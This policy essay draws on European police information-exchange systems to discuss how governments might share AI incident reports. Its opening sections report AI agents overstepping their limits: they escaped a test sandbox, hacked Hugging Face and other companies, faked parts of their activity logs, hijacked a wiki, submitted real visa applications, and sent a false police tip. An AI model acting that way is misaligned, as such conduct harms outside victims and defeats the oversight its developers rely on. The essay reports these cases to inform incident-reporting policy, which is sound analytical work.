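# What European police data exchange teaches about sharing AI incident reports across borders

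## What is an AI incident, and why would one government tell another about it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or a serious breach of security. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to report such events to a public authority. These models run in many countries, so a report that a company files in California may matter as much in Australia or France. Hardly any rules provide for sharing the report with those governments, though governments have begun to make agreements to do so.

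European police forces have faced a similar problem for decades. Each holds sensitive information that its neighbours could use, and each has reasons not to share it. They have built shared databases and message channels to deal with this, and auditors have documented in unusual detail how well those work. This evidence is about police, so any lesson for AI is an inference that depends on how similar the two kinds of information are. It therefore helps to be exact about what governments would send one another.

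They might also report near misses, which are events that could have caused such harm but did not. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure.

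An evaluation finding is a result from testing a model, such as evidence of a dangerous capability, and can exist even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in August 2026 that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, which meant that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra while it strengthened security.

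Officials do not all classify these events the same way. In October 2026 three US federal agencies published guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator had set. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the company suffers. The visa applications are a near miss by the definition above, but Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which runs a public monitor of AI events, sorts them into incidents and hazards. Two governments that exchange reports could therefore end up with totals that don't match, because one counts events like the visa applications and the other doesn't.

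### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Without being told to, the agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and obtained credentials and some private data while looking for them. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

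The OECD's monitor classifies this as an incident rather than a hazard. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry written partly by the monitor's own AI, explains that the malfunction led directly to an attack that compromised another company's infrastructure.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring, and its staff shut the attackers out and told law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it did not know which model had driven the attack. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. By the next day its investigators had connected the agents' activity with the intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public. So for several days Hugging Face had logs of the attack but did not know that the agents behind it were running at OpenAI, which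 had not noticed the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier chance to catch it. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident over an outage that the same activity had caused, but the leaders handling it did not know about the message board. They closed the holes they could see, and the tests resumed. A warning can fail to reach the people who need it even within one company.

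OpenAI also told the European Commission. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them bilaterally before going public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. By OpenAI's timeline, it told the Commission quickly, within about two days of the alarm on 19 July.

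The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). It then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to remarks by the Commission's Henna Virkkunen in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

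Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report the breach to Brussels. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach fits. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that the next one may not be. The Act also may not cover a model that escapes during testing, before it is put on the market. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* asks the Commission to clarify this, and notes that everything the public knows about the case depends on two companies' willingness to talk.

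California's officials reached a firmer answer, which was no. The state's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August a deputy director of that office, Jonathan Snow, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why this was likely. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, and three conditions have to hold at the same time:

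- The model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it does so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition arguable, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators, from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, published their findings in late August, and Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the first condition much easier to meet. The second is arguable too, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not deceit. The third is the hardest to meet, because an analysis by the California State Assembly puts catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1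 billion in damage, and a break-in with no injuries and limited losses falls far short of that.

Their objection to this design seems right. A company has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether the event points to catastrophe, before it is required to send the state a report, even though the report is supposed to help answer those questions.

### Who has to report, to whom, and how fast

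These were the duties in December 2026. In the EU's law, "high-risk" refers to AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit, and "systemic risk" refers to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast | Can the report go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes, to countries with a confidentiality agreement |
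| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National authority, which must notify the Commission | 15 days at most, sooner for the gravest | Yes, on the same condition |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No foreign recipient named |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined essentially as in California | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours | Arnold and Llerena identify no route |
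| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | State agency | 72 hours | Arnold and Llerena identify no route |
| US federal process (begun October 2026) | Incidents involving advanced models | Federal officials; the process is still in design | "Immediately" | Not settled |

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The high-risk row is weaker for now because EU lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for those systems. The Commission published draft guidance on reporting under Article 73 in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious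 AI Incidents*.

The federal row describes an intention more than a law. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal statute clearly requires a company to report a breakout. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it asked Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the War Department, to design a way for them to do so. A day later, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guidance on control incidents. The guidance is voluntary, but its recommendations are extensive and include tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and reports on near misses as well as incidents.

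The last column has the least in it. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements, but does not require it. In the United States, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send its own report on incidents to the Legislature and the Governor, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what a state agency may pass on from assessments of a company's internal use of its models, and they see no sense in leaving information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". If a report can be kept from the federal government, it is unlikely to reach a foreign one.

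Speakers at a NIST workshop in May 2026 distinguished incident reporting, a formal notice that usually goes one way from a company to an authority within a deadline, from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. Their slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. Nearly everything in the table is reporting, and the laws barely cover exchange between governments, which would be sharing.

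The reporting duties also do not produce regular reports yet. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the company has since reported the incident to the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when the report arrived. In another case that summer, named after the software repository RubyGems, the AI Office knew of the event and was in touch with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI handled notification worse in Australia than in the EU. After one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before telling the government, by email to a general public inbox.

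The fullest proposal for repairing the duties themselves is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026 by a think tank on AI governance. Its starting point is that people learned of the summer's incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The EU received a notice about Hugging Face, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor any routine sharing of lessons with other developers. METR and Redwood Research did investigate, on terms that OpenAI set: they could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

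1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, meaning some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
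7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and see that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports most of this list. Near-miss reporting might have caught the signs in late May, and with reliable attribution, Hugging Face would have known whose agents it was fighting. But the seven points cover what companies owe to authorities and to one another, and none would get a report from one government to another.

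Another criticism is that the whole approach is too narrow. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download cannot observe what goes wrong with it afterwards, so a duty on developers will miss those events. They also note that no standards exist yet for describing an AI incident, and that New York's law gives some companies an incentive not to report. The lack of standards matters most for exchange, because a foreign reader has less context than a domestic one and depends more on the form.

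### What a government gains from a foreign report, and what its own costs it

The most obvious reason to share an incident report is to warn others. Matias and Zhang recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers went through their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic published its three break-ins nine days later. The first report led to others because developers now knew what to look for. A government that hears of a new kind of failure abroad can likewise ask its own companies and agencies to check their records for it. A country with no frontier developer of its own needs such reports even more, since the victim (a health portal, a wiki) may be within its borders while the logs that would explain the event are in another jurisdiction.

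A report may also contain a fix. The agents left OpenAI's sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a commercial product that manages software packages. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor, but every other organisation that ran the product had also been exposed. Arnold and Llerena argue in general terms that governments should be able to pass such findings to vulnerable companies, and findings about a software flaw are just as useful to companies in other countries.

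Shared reports can also reveal patterns, though this takes longer. In September Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after it found information online and guessed credentials. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) discusses this alongside the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI. Any one of these cases could look like bad luck, but together they suggest that tests of hacking ability repeatedly lead to agents getting into strangers' computers. Hoefer argues that with enough reports, officials could also learn which safeguards catch failures and which alarming events seldom lead to harm.

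The companies in all of these cases are American, though, so the US government could in principle see this pattern without help, while the EU, the UK and Australia could not. In return, allies can probably offer the results of their own testing and whatever their regulators collect. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved in the breach, and found them increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations with many steps. OpenAI (2026) cited that result in its first statement on the breach. Arnold and Llerena expect the AI Office to also receive information useful to public safety in the United States.

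A government has to weigh this against the drawbacks of making its own report, for which there is much less evidence. Nobody has measured these drawbacks for AI, so the discussion below is based partly on what companies have to fear.

The first risk of sharing a report is that it leaks. A useful report may describe a weakness that the vendor has not yet fixed, or a company's trade secrets, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The second risk is legal liability for the company. Hoefer observes that a candid report lists what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or a prosecutor would want. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after the company had disclosed the breach. The government that passes a report on also bears some risk, because firms will tell their own regulator less if they see their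 confidential disclosures used in a foreign court. A good part of what regulators learned in 2026 came from disclosures that companies may have had no duty to make.

Embarrassment matters less, though it seems to delay disclosure. OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Police in Philadelphia criticised Anthropic after one of its models sent them a false tip in July and they heard about it only in October. Governments can be embarrassed too, because telling a neighbour about an incident may mean admitting that their regulator missed it or that their law did not cover it, as California's officials had to explain in public.

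Finally, sharing a report can give away a commercial or military advantage. A report on a national champion's worst failure is useful to that company's foreign rivals and to investors (Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026). Evaluation findings are even more sensitive. A finding that a model can carry out cyberattacks by itself is a safety warning, but it also reveals a potential weapon, and a state may want to keep it secret for the same reason its allies want to know about it. The White House chose an official of the War Department to design its reporting process, and the National Security Agency is one of the three agencies that receive the voluntary reports, which suggests that the US government sees military value in them.

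The government that receives a report therefore gets most of the benefit, while the one that sends it bears most of the burden. Police forces face the same imbalance. An officer who passes a name to another country may expose an informant or spoil a case at home, and any resulting arrest may happen abroad and be credited to another force. Europe's police forces answer to sovereign states, which in practice decide for themselves how much to share even where they have agreed to share, and the data are among the most sensitive that governments hold. These forces have exchanged data for decades under auditors and data protection authorities who publish their findings, so it is possible to compare what states promised with what they did. That comparison is not yet possible for AI incidents, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the laws of New York and Illinois have not taken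 effect.

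## How do European police forces exchange information?

European police forces exchange information through several systems, which follow four basic designs. States can write entries on a shared list, let one another search their national databases, pass messages and data through a central agency, or accept a legal duty to answer questions. The designs differ in when the state that holds a piece of information gives up control of it. A government that holds an AI incident report would also have to choose when to give up control of it.

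In an imaginary case, robbers hold up a jeweller's shop in Lyon and drive off in a stolen car. One cuts a hand on the display case and leaves blood. The French police have the blood and the car's number plate, and they later learn a suspect's name and a phone number the gang used. Each clue suits a different system for exchanging information with police in other countries.

### A shared list: the Schengen Information System

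The number plate can go into the Schengen Information System (SIS), which began in 1995. Police, border guards, customs officers and immigration authorities now search it in 31 countries: the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. An EU agency called eu-LISA runs the central database.

An officer in Lyon creates an alert, an entry used to ask other states to act when they find a person or object. The alert identifies the car and the action to take. The French could ask whoever finds the car to seize it as evidence. If they would rather find the rest of the gang first, they could ask for a discreet check, in which officers note where the car was and who was in it without letting the driver know that anyone is looking for it.

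The alert goes to the central system, and from there to the national copies that most countries keep. According to eu-LISA's *2025 SIS Annual Statistics* (2026), Denmark, Finland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Slovenia have no copy and search the central system directly. Two days later, a roadside camera in Belgium might read the plate and check it against SIS. More than two thirds of all searches in 2025 were automatic, like this one.

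This match is called a hit. A Belgian patrol sees the alert and the action to take, stops the car and seizes it. The officers can do this at any hour without permission from Lyon. They then report the hit to Belgium's SIRENE (Supplementary Information Request at the National Entries) office. Every country in SIS has one of these offices, as does Europol, the EU's police agency, and they exchange information that doesn't fit in the alert. The Belgian office would tell the French office where the car was and who was driving. The French office might ask the Belgians to leave the interior untouched for forensic tests. The 2018 law on SIS requires an office to answer such a request within 12 hours, or immediately in the most serious cases, such as terrorism.

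France decides whether to share the alert only once, when it creates it. Authorised officers in 30 other countries can then see it, and France can't know beforehand who they will be. This is tolerable because an alert contains so little information. The sensitive part of the file, such as how the police came to suspect this gang, stays in Lyon unless the French SIRENE office chooses to send it.

At the end of 2025 SIS held about 94.6 million alerts, and only a small share of them concerned fugitives. 98% were for objects such as vehicles, number plates and identity documents. Of the nearly two million alerts on people, three quarters were about immigration. In those cases a state had either ordered someone from outside the EU to leave or wanted other states to refuse that person entry.

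*EU bolsters Schengen database with real-time alerts on terrorist suspects* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that from 15 October 2026 states could issue "information alerts" in SIS on suspected terrorists and serious criminals, based on material from trusted non-EU countries and international organisations. Europol supports states in doing so. A country without access to SIS can therefore get a warning to European border officers if a state inside the system agrees to issue it.

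### Linked databases: the Prüm system

The blood is harder to put on a list because nobody knows whose it is, but the French police can use the Prüm system to check whether another country has the robber's DNA on file. The system is named after the German town where seven countries signed a convention in 2005, and EU decisions extended it to the whole Union in 2008. It covers DNA, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. Each state keeps its own files and lets the others search them, so there is no central database.

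For the blood, the process runs as follows:

1. A French laboratory turns the sample into a DNA profile, a code that represents a set of places in the genome where people differ. The profile gets a reference number and carries no name.
2. France's national contact point, the only office that may run the search, sends the profile to the databases of other states.
3. Each database compares it automatically and returns a hit or no hit. With a hit, say from Austria, comes the reference number of the Austrian record and the matching profile, so that a specialist can check the match by eye.
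4. France asks Austria whose profile it is, and Austria decides what to send.

This is a hit/no-hit search. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on automated data exchange for police cooperation* (2022) put the automatic reply at seconds or minutes and the personal details after a hit at weeks or even months. The Commission was arguing for a reform, so it had some reason to emphasize the slow cases, but its explanation for the delay is convincing. The 2008 decisions set common rules for the search but left the follow-up to each state's national law, so a French officer might face different procedures for hits in Austria and Portugal.

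States accept the arrangement because it exposes little of their data. Austria can let its neighbours search its DNA database without showing them who is in it. If French police get a hit, they learn that Austria has a record of that person, which already reveals something. But Austria decides case by case whether to release the name. With a shared list, it would have to decide in advance for everyone in the database.

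A search of this kind might have let Hugging Face trace its attackers to OpenAI sooner. This inference may not hold, because the logs of AI agents may lack the common format that lets laboratories compare DNA profiles.

Even within Prüm, vehicle searches need no second step. A contact point that enters a complete number plate or chassis number immediately gets the details of the vehicle and its owner. These searches run over Eucaris, a network that directly links national vehicle registers. States seem willing to drop the second step for data they consider less sensitive than DNA.

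### A hub: SIENA and the Europol Information System

Prüm doesn't cover phone numbers, so the French police can't use it to search for the gang's number, and they may not know which country has information about it. Europol offers two tools for such cases.

One is SIENA, the Secure Information Exchange Network Application, which works much like a secure email service for police. The French unit writes a message with the phone number, picks the recipients, and attaches a handling code, a label showing what they may do with the information. If the unit picks Spain, Italy and Europol, those three get the message and can reply over the same network. Nobody else can find the message by searching. This protects the sender well, but the sender has to guess who might know something.

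The Europol Information System is a central database of people suspected or convicted of serious cross-border crimes, along with related items such as phones and cars. States enter their own data, by hand or with software that copies it from national systems. Police can then search the database without having to guess which country has relevant information. If Dutch police entered a phone number in a drugs case, French police searching for that number a year later would find it, and the two forces would discover that they were after the same people.

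How much the French can see next depends on why the Dutch supplied the data. Under Europol's 2016 Regulation, other states can read information supplied for cross-checking unless the supplying state has restricted it. Europol separately stores more sensitive material that states send for analysis of particular criminal groups. A search of that material shows only whether there is a match, and Europol must then ask the state that supplied it whether the French may see more.

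A hub only has the information its members send it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on Europol* (2026), published on 24 June, says that information on crime remains fragmented across authorities and systems, which leaves gaps in the EU's picture of criminal networks. The Commission wants the information that states exchange and manage at national level to become systematically available to Europol. Much would depend on the details, but states could move from selecting what they share towards sharing information unless there is a reason not to.

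The proposal would replace the 2016 Regulation. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must both agree to it first. The last big reform in this field, Prüm II, took 27 months from proposal to signature. The 2016 rules therefore still apply in late 2026.

### A duty to answer: Directive (EU) 2023/977

By now the French police have the name of a suspect who used to live in Spain. They want his old address and the names of people he worked with. No database is likely to contain all of that, so they have to ask someone.

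A 2006 EU law already required states to answer such questions within eight hours in urgent cases and within 14 days at most. States often missed these deadlines when a judge had to approve the release of information. Officers could also choose among several channels, so the same request often went out more than once. The European Parliament (2023) adopted its position on a replacement law in March 2023, and Directive (EU) 2023/977 followed in May.

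Under the Directive, each state sets up a single point of contact, one national office through which requests from abroad enter and leave, and staffs it around the clock. The French office sends its question to the Spanish one and states whether it is urgent, and if so why. The Spanish office finds out which authority has the answer and replies by a deadline that depends on the urgency and on where the information is:

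- **Eight hours** for an urgent request, if the office or a police force can look the answer up directly in a database.
- **Three days** for an urgent request, if they have to get the answer from another public authority or a private company.
- **Seven days** for any other request.

Spain may take longer if a Spanish judge has to authorise the release, but it has to tell France about the delay and explain it. Spain may refuse only on grounds listed in the Directive. The two offices should normally use SIENA, and they should copy in Europol if the crime falls within its remit. States have until June 2027 to put the SIENA rule into their laws.

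The Directive also covers information that nobody has asked for. If Spanish police have objective reasons to believe that something they know could help another state with a serious crime, they have to send it. This is probably the police rule closest to what an exchange of AI incident reports would need, because a government can't ask about a failure it has never heard of. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could have asked about the message board that its staff noticed in May. The comparison is an inference from the Directive's wording, though, and a duty to volunteer information is hard to enforce because the state that should receive it doesn't know what it is missing.

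A directive binds officers only once their own country has written it into national law. States had until 12 December 2024 to do this. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists 18 states, two thirds of the Union, that had not fully done so, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The Commission sent each of the 18 a letter of formal notice, the first step of a procedure that can end at the EU's Court of Justice. Some have probably caught up since, so the list does not show the position in December 2026.

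### What the Prüm II Regulation changes

After France gets a DNA hit in Austria, it still needs a second step to learn the person's name. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/982* (2024), known as Prüm II, is meant to speed up that step and also rebuilds the connections between the databases.

Under the 2008 rules, each state connects separately to every other state. Each of the 27 states therefore needs 26 connections, and because each connection serves two states, the total is 27 × 26 / 2 = 351. According to the Regulation's preamble, states need these connections for each category of data, so DNA and fingerprints together require 702. The Commission's evaluation found that states had never built some of them, which left some databases inaccessible.

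Prüm II puts a central router in the middle. Each state connects to it once, which makes 27 connections, and the same connection also carries DNA, fingerprints and facial images. The advantage grows with the number of members: a 28th state would need 27 new connections per category under the old design and only one under the new. (Strictly speaking, Denmark has an opt-out and Prüm II does not bind it. The other 26 states need 26 connections, and Europol's own connection brings the number back to 27.)

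The French contact point will submit its DNA profile to the router once, and the router will send it simultaneously to all the other databases or only to those the French select. The router will then collect the matches and can rank them. It will not store any of the DNA data, and eu-LISA, which operates it, will not have access to the personal data that pass through. A central router is also a shared point of failure. If it breaks down, eu-LISA will have to notify all users automatically, and the states will have to use whatever alternative they have agreed. Vehicle searches would not be affected because they stay on Eucaris.

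When a state first connects, it will also have to compare its entire DNA database with those of all the other states, and regularly compare new profiles after that. Blood from an unsolved robbery ten years ago could then produce a match even if nobody is still working on the case.

#### The 48-hour rule

Once France has a confirmed match, Austria has 48 hours to return "core data": the person's names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality and gender, when, where and for which offence the police took the sample, and the case number and the authority in charge. If the Austrian profile comes from another unidentified trace, Austria can return only the details of the sample and the case, but the French can still learn that the same person was at two crime scenes.

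The clock starts later than it might seem. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, summarises the deadline as 48 hours from a confirmed match, but the Regulation requires three things to have happened:

- The search has produced a match.
- A qualified member of staff has confirmed the match manually. This is normally someone in the state that ran the search, though with DNA the other state may do it.
- The state that wants the data has sent a description of the facts and named the offence, so that the other side can judge whether the request is proportionate.

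France can therefore delay the process as much as Austria can if a French laboratory takes a month to confirm the match. Austria may also exceed the limit if Austrian law requires a judge's approval.

It is not entirely clear how free Austria is to refuse to return core data. The Regulation says that the data "shall be returned", but only after a human decision, and its preamble says that states should keep control over the release. eucrim's *Prüm II Regulation Enters Into Force* traces the emphasis on a human decision to demands from the European Parliament. When Europol runs the search, the state only has to decide within 48 hours whether to return the data. This weaker wording suggests that a state may refuse Europol but has to return the data when another state runs the search.

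If 48 hours pass without a reply, nothing happens automatically. The router does not release the name, and the Regulation has no specific penalty for lateness. But the Regulation will let officials see how many confirmed matches led to an exchange of core data and how many did not. They mostly couldn't see this when the follow-up happened under 27 national laws.

If the French want more than the core data, such as the Austrian case file or a list of the man's associates, they have to send an ordinary request under Directive 2023/977.

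#### Faces, names and Europol's data

Prüm II adds two kinds of data. One is facial images of suspects and convicted people, and of victims where national law allows it. Police may search these images only when investigating crimes with a maximum sentence of at least a year. As with DNA, the other state first returns possible matches without names, and a person has to check the matches.

The other is an index of police records, called EPRIS. It would let the French search for their suspect by name without first guessing that he lived in Spain. They enter at least two of his first name, family name and date of birth, and the software turns the names into strings of characters that nobody is supposed to be able to convert back. Each participating country compares the strings with its own index. The French learn how many matches there are, in which countries, and how good they are. They then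 send a reasoned request over SIENA to the countries that interest them, and each decides "without delay" whether to share what it has. No 48-hour limit applies. Joining EPRIS is voluntary, and a state can search the others' indexes only if it opens its own.

Prüm II also brings Europol into the system. Europol has received a large amount of biometric data from non-EU countries, including information from battlefields, that national police often could not search. They will be able to search it through the router, and Europol will be able to search national databases with this data. If Europol finds a match, it must tell the state holding the matching record which country the data came from, and it needs that state's consent to use the result.

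#### How far Prüm II has come

Most of this is not in operation yet. The Regulation entered into force on 25 April 2024, but the new search rules depend on the router, which eu-LISA is still building. eu-LISA's goal for the year, according to its *Outlook 2026*, was a first version with only the essential functions. It plans to start operating the router in the second quarter of 2027.

States may use the router from its start date but don't have to until a year later, and the Commission can postpone that deadline by up to another year. They have two years from the start date to make facial images available. If eu-LISA keeps to its schedule, states will have to use the router from 2028 or 2029 and make facial images available by 2029. The index of police records starts on a separate date, which the Commission will set once Europol has tested the index. The 48-hour rule applies only to states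 that use the router, so in December 2026 it does not apply anywhere. French police with an Austrian DNA hit still depend on Austrian law to get the person's name.

The table compares the systems at each point where information could stop moving.

| System | Who holds the data | What a searcher sees | Who decides on release | What happens if nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | A central database, with copies in most countries | The alert and the action to take | The state that issues the alert, in advance | Officers can still act on the alert; only the follow-up has to wait |
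| Prüm, as it works now | Each state | DNA and fingerprints: a match or no match, without a name. Vehicles: the owner's details | For names, the state with the record, under its own law | The searcher knows that a match exists but not who it is; there is no common deadline |
| Prüm II, once the router runs | Each state; the router stores none of the biometric data | The same for DNA and fingerprints, plus possible matches for faces | A person in the state with the record | The 48 hours run out, and the match counts in the statistics as one without an exchange |
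| SIENA | The sender and the recipients it picks | Nothing; there is no search | The sender | The question stays open, unless another law sets a deadline |
| Europol Information System | Europol, on behalf of the states that supply the data | The entry, unless its supplier has restricted it | The state that supplied the data | The searcher can use what the entry shows but gets nothing further |
| Directive 2023/977 | Each state | Nothing; the officer asks a question | The requested state, sometimes with a judge's approval | The state breaks EU law, and the Commission can take it to court, but the officer still has no answer |

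## Do states use the systems they have agreed to?

States mostly use the systems they have agreed to, but often years late and only in part. Using a system has four stages: connecting to it, entering data, searching what other states have entered, and acting when a search finds something. States search a great deal, but it is hard to say how often they act on what they find, because hardly anyone keeps count.

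### Connecting

EU law gave states until 26 August 2011 to start exchanging DNA, fingerprints and vehicle data through Prüm. Before a state could begin, it had to fill in questionnaires, do a test run and receive a visit from experts of states that were already taking part. The Council then authorised it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) counts how many EU states had got that far:

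| Year | DNA | Fingerprints | Vehicle data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| 2014 | 22 | 18 | 19 |
| 2017 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| 2020 | 26 | 26 | 25 |

These numbers make the states look better connected than they were. For DNA and fingerprints, an authorised state still had to build a separate connection to each partner, and many didn't. Around the end of 2020, 26 EU states and the United Kingdom had authorisation for DNA. Those 27 countries could have built 351 connections, or 93% of the 378 that would have been possible if Italy had been ready too. They had built 72% of the 378. About three quarters of the missing connections were between countries that were both authorised. The figure for fingerprints was 71%, and Greece had authorisation for both kinds of data but no connections.

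The gaps have shrunk slowly since then. The Council of the European Union's *Implementation of the provisions on information exchange of the "Prüm Decisions"* (February 2026) is a table that the Council updates from what states report. Its rows add up to about 270 of the 351 possible fingerprint connections within the EU, or just over three quarters. Only Austria has fingerprint connections to all 26 other members. Italy exchanges fingerprints with three states (Austria, Germany and Croatia), and so does Ireland (Austria, Romania and Czechia). Sweden got its authorisation in 2015 and is still testing its connection with Germany. France and Poland have put their tests with each other on hold.

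The count could be off by a few, because nobody seems to check the countries' lists of partners against each other. For DNA, Estonia and Sweden each list Norway as a partner, but Norway lists only Austria. For fingerprints, Slovenia lists Estonia, but Estonia does not list Slovenia.

A connection can also be partial. Belgium and ten other states search each other's fingerprint records. Belgium also answers searches from 13 other countries but sends them none of its own, except in terrorism cases. For those cases, it has a two-way exchange with 20 states.

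Some states told the European Commission that they did not make all the connections because building and maintaining them was complex and took money and staff. They concentrated on the partners that mattered most to them. Slow testing was another reason. The Council's working group did not settle the questionnaires until 2010, a year before the deadline, and each evaluation needed a test run, a visit and a report that several countries had to coordinate.

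But states also left help unused. Germany led a team of experts that travelled to states with technical problems, Europol ran a helpdesk, and the Commission offered funding. Only three states said that the team or the helpdesk had supported them. In 2012 the Commission concluded that the main thing missing was "political will and appropriate prioritisation". The Commission is not a neutral judge of its own deadlines, but cost alone does not easily explain why states left the helpdesk unused.

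States were also late in adopting systems other than Prüm. Fourteen missed the May 2018 deadline for writing the EU's rules on passenger name records (the booking data that airlines hold) into national law. Some states also missed the deadlines for Eurosur, a network through which border authorities share information about the EU's external borders.

### Entering data

A connected state can still contribute little. In SIS, France, Italy and Germany together held 55% of the alerts at the end of 2025, according to eu-LISA. That is not far above their share of the population of the countries in the system, which is a little under half.

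Smaller states differ more. Finland and Slovakia each have about five and a half million people, yet Finland had about 298,000 alerts in SIS and Slovakia had 2.4 million. Most of the difference comes from issued documents, such as passports and identity cards, for which Slovakia had 2.05 million alerts and Finland 264,000. The two countries probably have different routines for passing reports of lost documents on to SIS, since Slovaks are unlikely to lose eight times as many documents as Finns.

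A state's alert count is also a poor measure of how much it helps its neighbours. Alerts on people made up 2% of the total in 2025 but produced 82% of the hits. That is roughly one reported hit for every seven alerts on people and one for every 1,400 on objects.

#### Foreign fighters, 2014 to 2015

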